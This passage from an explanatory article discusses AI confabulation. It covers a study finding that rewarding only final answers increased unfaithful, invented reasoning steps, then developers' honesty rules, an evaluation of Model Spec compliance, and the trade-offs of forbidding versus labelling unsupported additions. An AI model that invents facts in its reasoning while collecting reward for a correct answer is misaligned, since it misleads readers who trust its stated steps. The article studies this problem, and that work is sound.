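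Rewarding only the final answer can make unsupported additions worse. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that it increased unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers in small models. A model could invent a fact in its reasoning and still receive the full reward if its final answer was right. The paper proposes rewarding faithful steps as well, but this requires a judge model to assess part of the result.

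### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that by default a model should not mislead anyone by making "intentionally untrue statements" or withholding important information. It also asks models to be open about their confidence and to make uncertainty clear when needed.

A rule against intentional falsehood doesn't obviously cover confabulation, which involves no intent to deceive. The guidance on uncertainty fits invented explanations better. It allows a model to give an informed guess and encourages it to state its assumptions. For example, a model asked about colleges in Rochester should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant another Rochester.

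The 2025 version also allows deliberate invention when nobody expects the truth. If a user asks for a fake government unemployment figure for a satirical article, the model can supply one, but the same figure in an ordinary summary would mislead the reader.

In August 2026, OpenAI updated the document to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Anthropic says its constitution for Claude models sets high standards of honesty and explains how Claude should weigh competing values.

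Models don't always follow written rules. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the text-related parts of the *Model Spec*. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, so bias towards its own answers may have raised its score. The prompts cover everything from tone to safety, so these percentages don't measure how often the models invent details.

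### Forbidding additions or labelling them

A developer could forbid all unsupported additions, as Vectara does when it tells models not to infer. A model following that rule might answer a question about supplement X with, "Four of 30 patients said they slept better. The report doesn't explain how X might work." If the developer allowed labelled additions, the model could continue, "Some sleep aids act through melatonin, but nothing in the report shows that X does."

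The strict version is easier to check and suits a reader who wants to know what a document contains. It works less well for clinical notes, because doctors need a working diagnosis, and it may frustrate a user who already knows the source is thin and wants help interpreting it.

Labelling inferences works only if the model can tell which statements came from the source, and detectors and judge models often get this wrong. A partly labelled answer could be worse than one with no labels. If a note marks two statements as inferences, a doctor may assume everything else came from the patient, including a pack-a-day smoking habit the model made up. Labels can also disappear when another model summarises the text, since models often drop hedges.

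Presenting arguments on both sides is another way to show doubt, but in the small experiment that tested it, people accepted fewer right answers than when they saw only an argument in favour.

Whether labelling helps also depends on what the model adds. A possible mechanism, labelled as such, gives the reader something to investigate. A prevalence figure is riskier because people may repeat the number without its label. The model could instead give a known range for similar diseases and say that the figure for disease Y is missing. Labelling an invented study as "inferred" doesn't help, because there is no paper for the reader to find.
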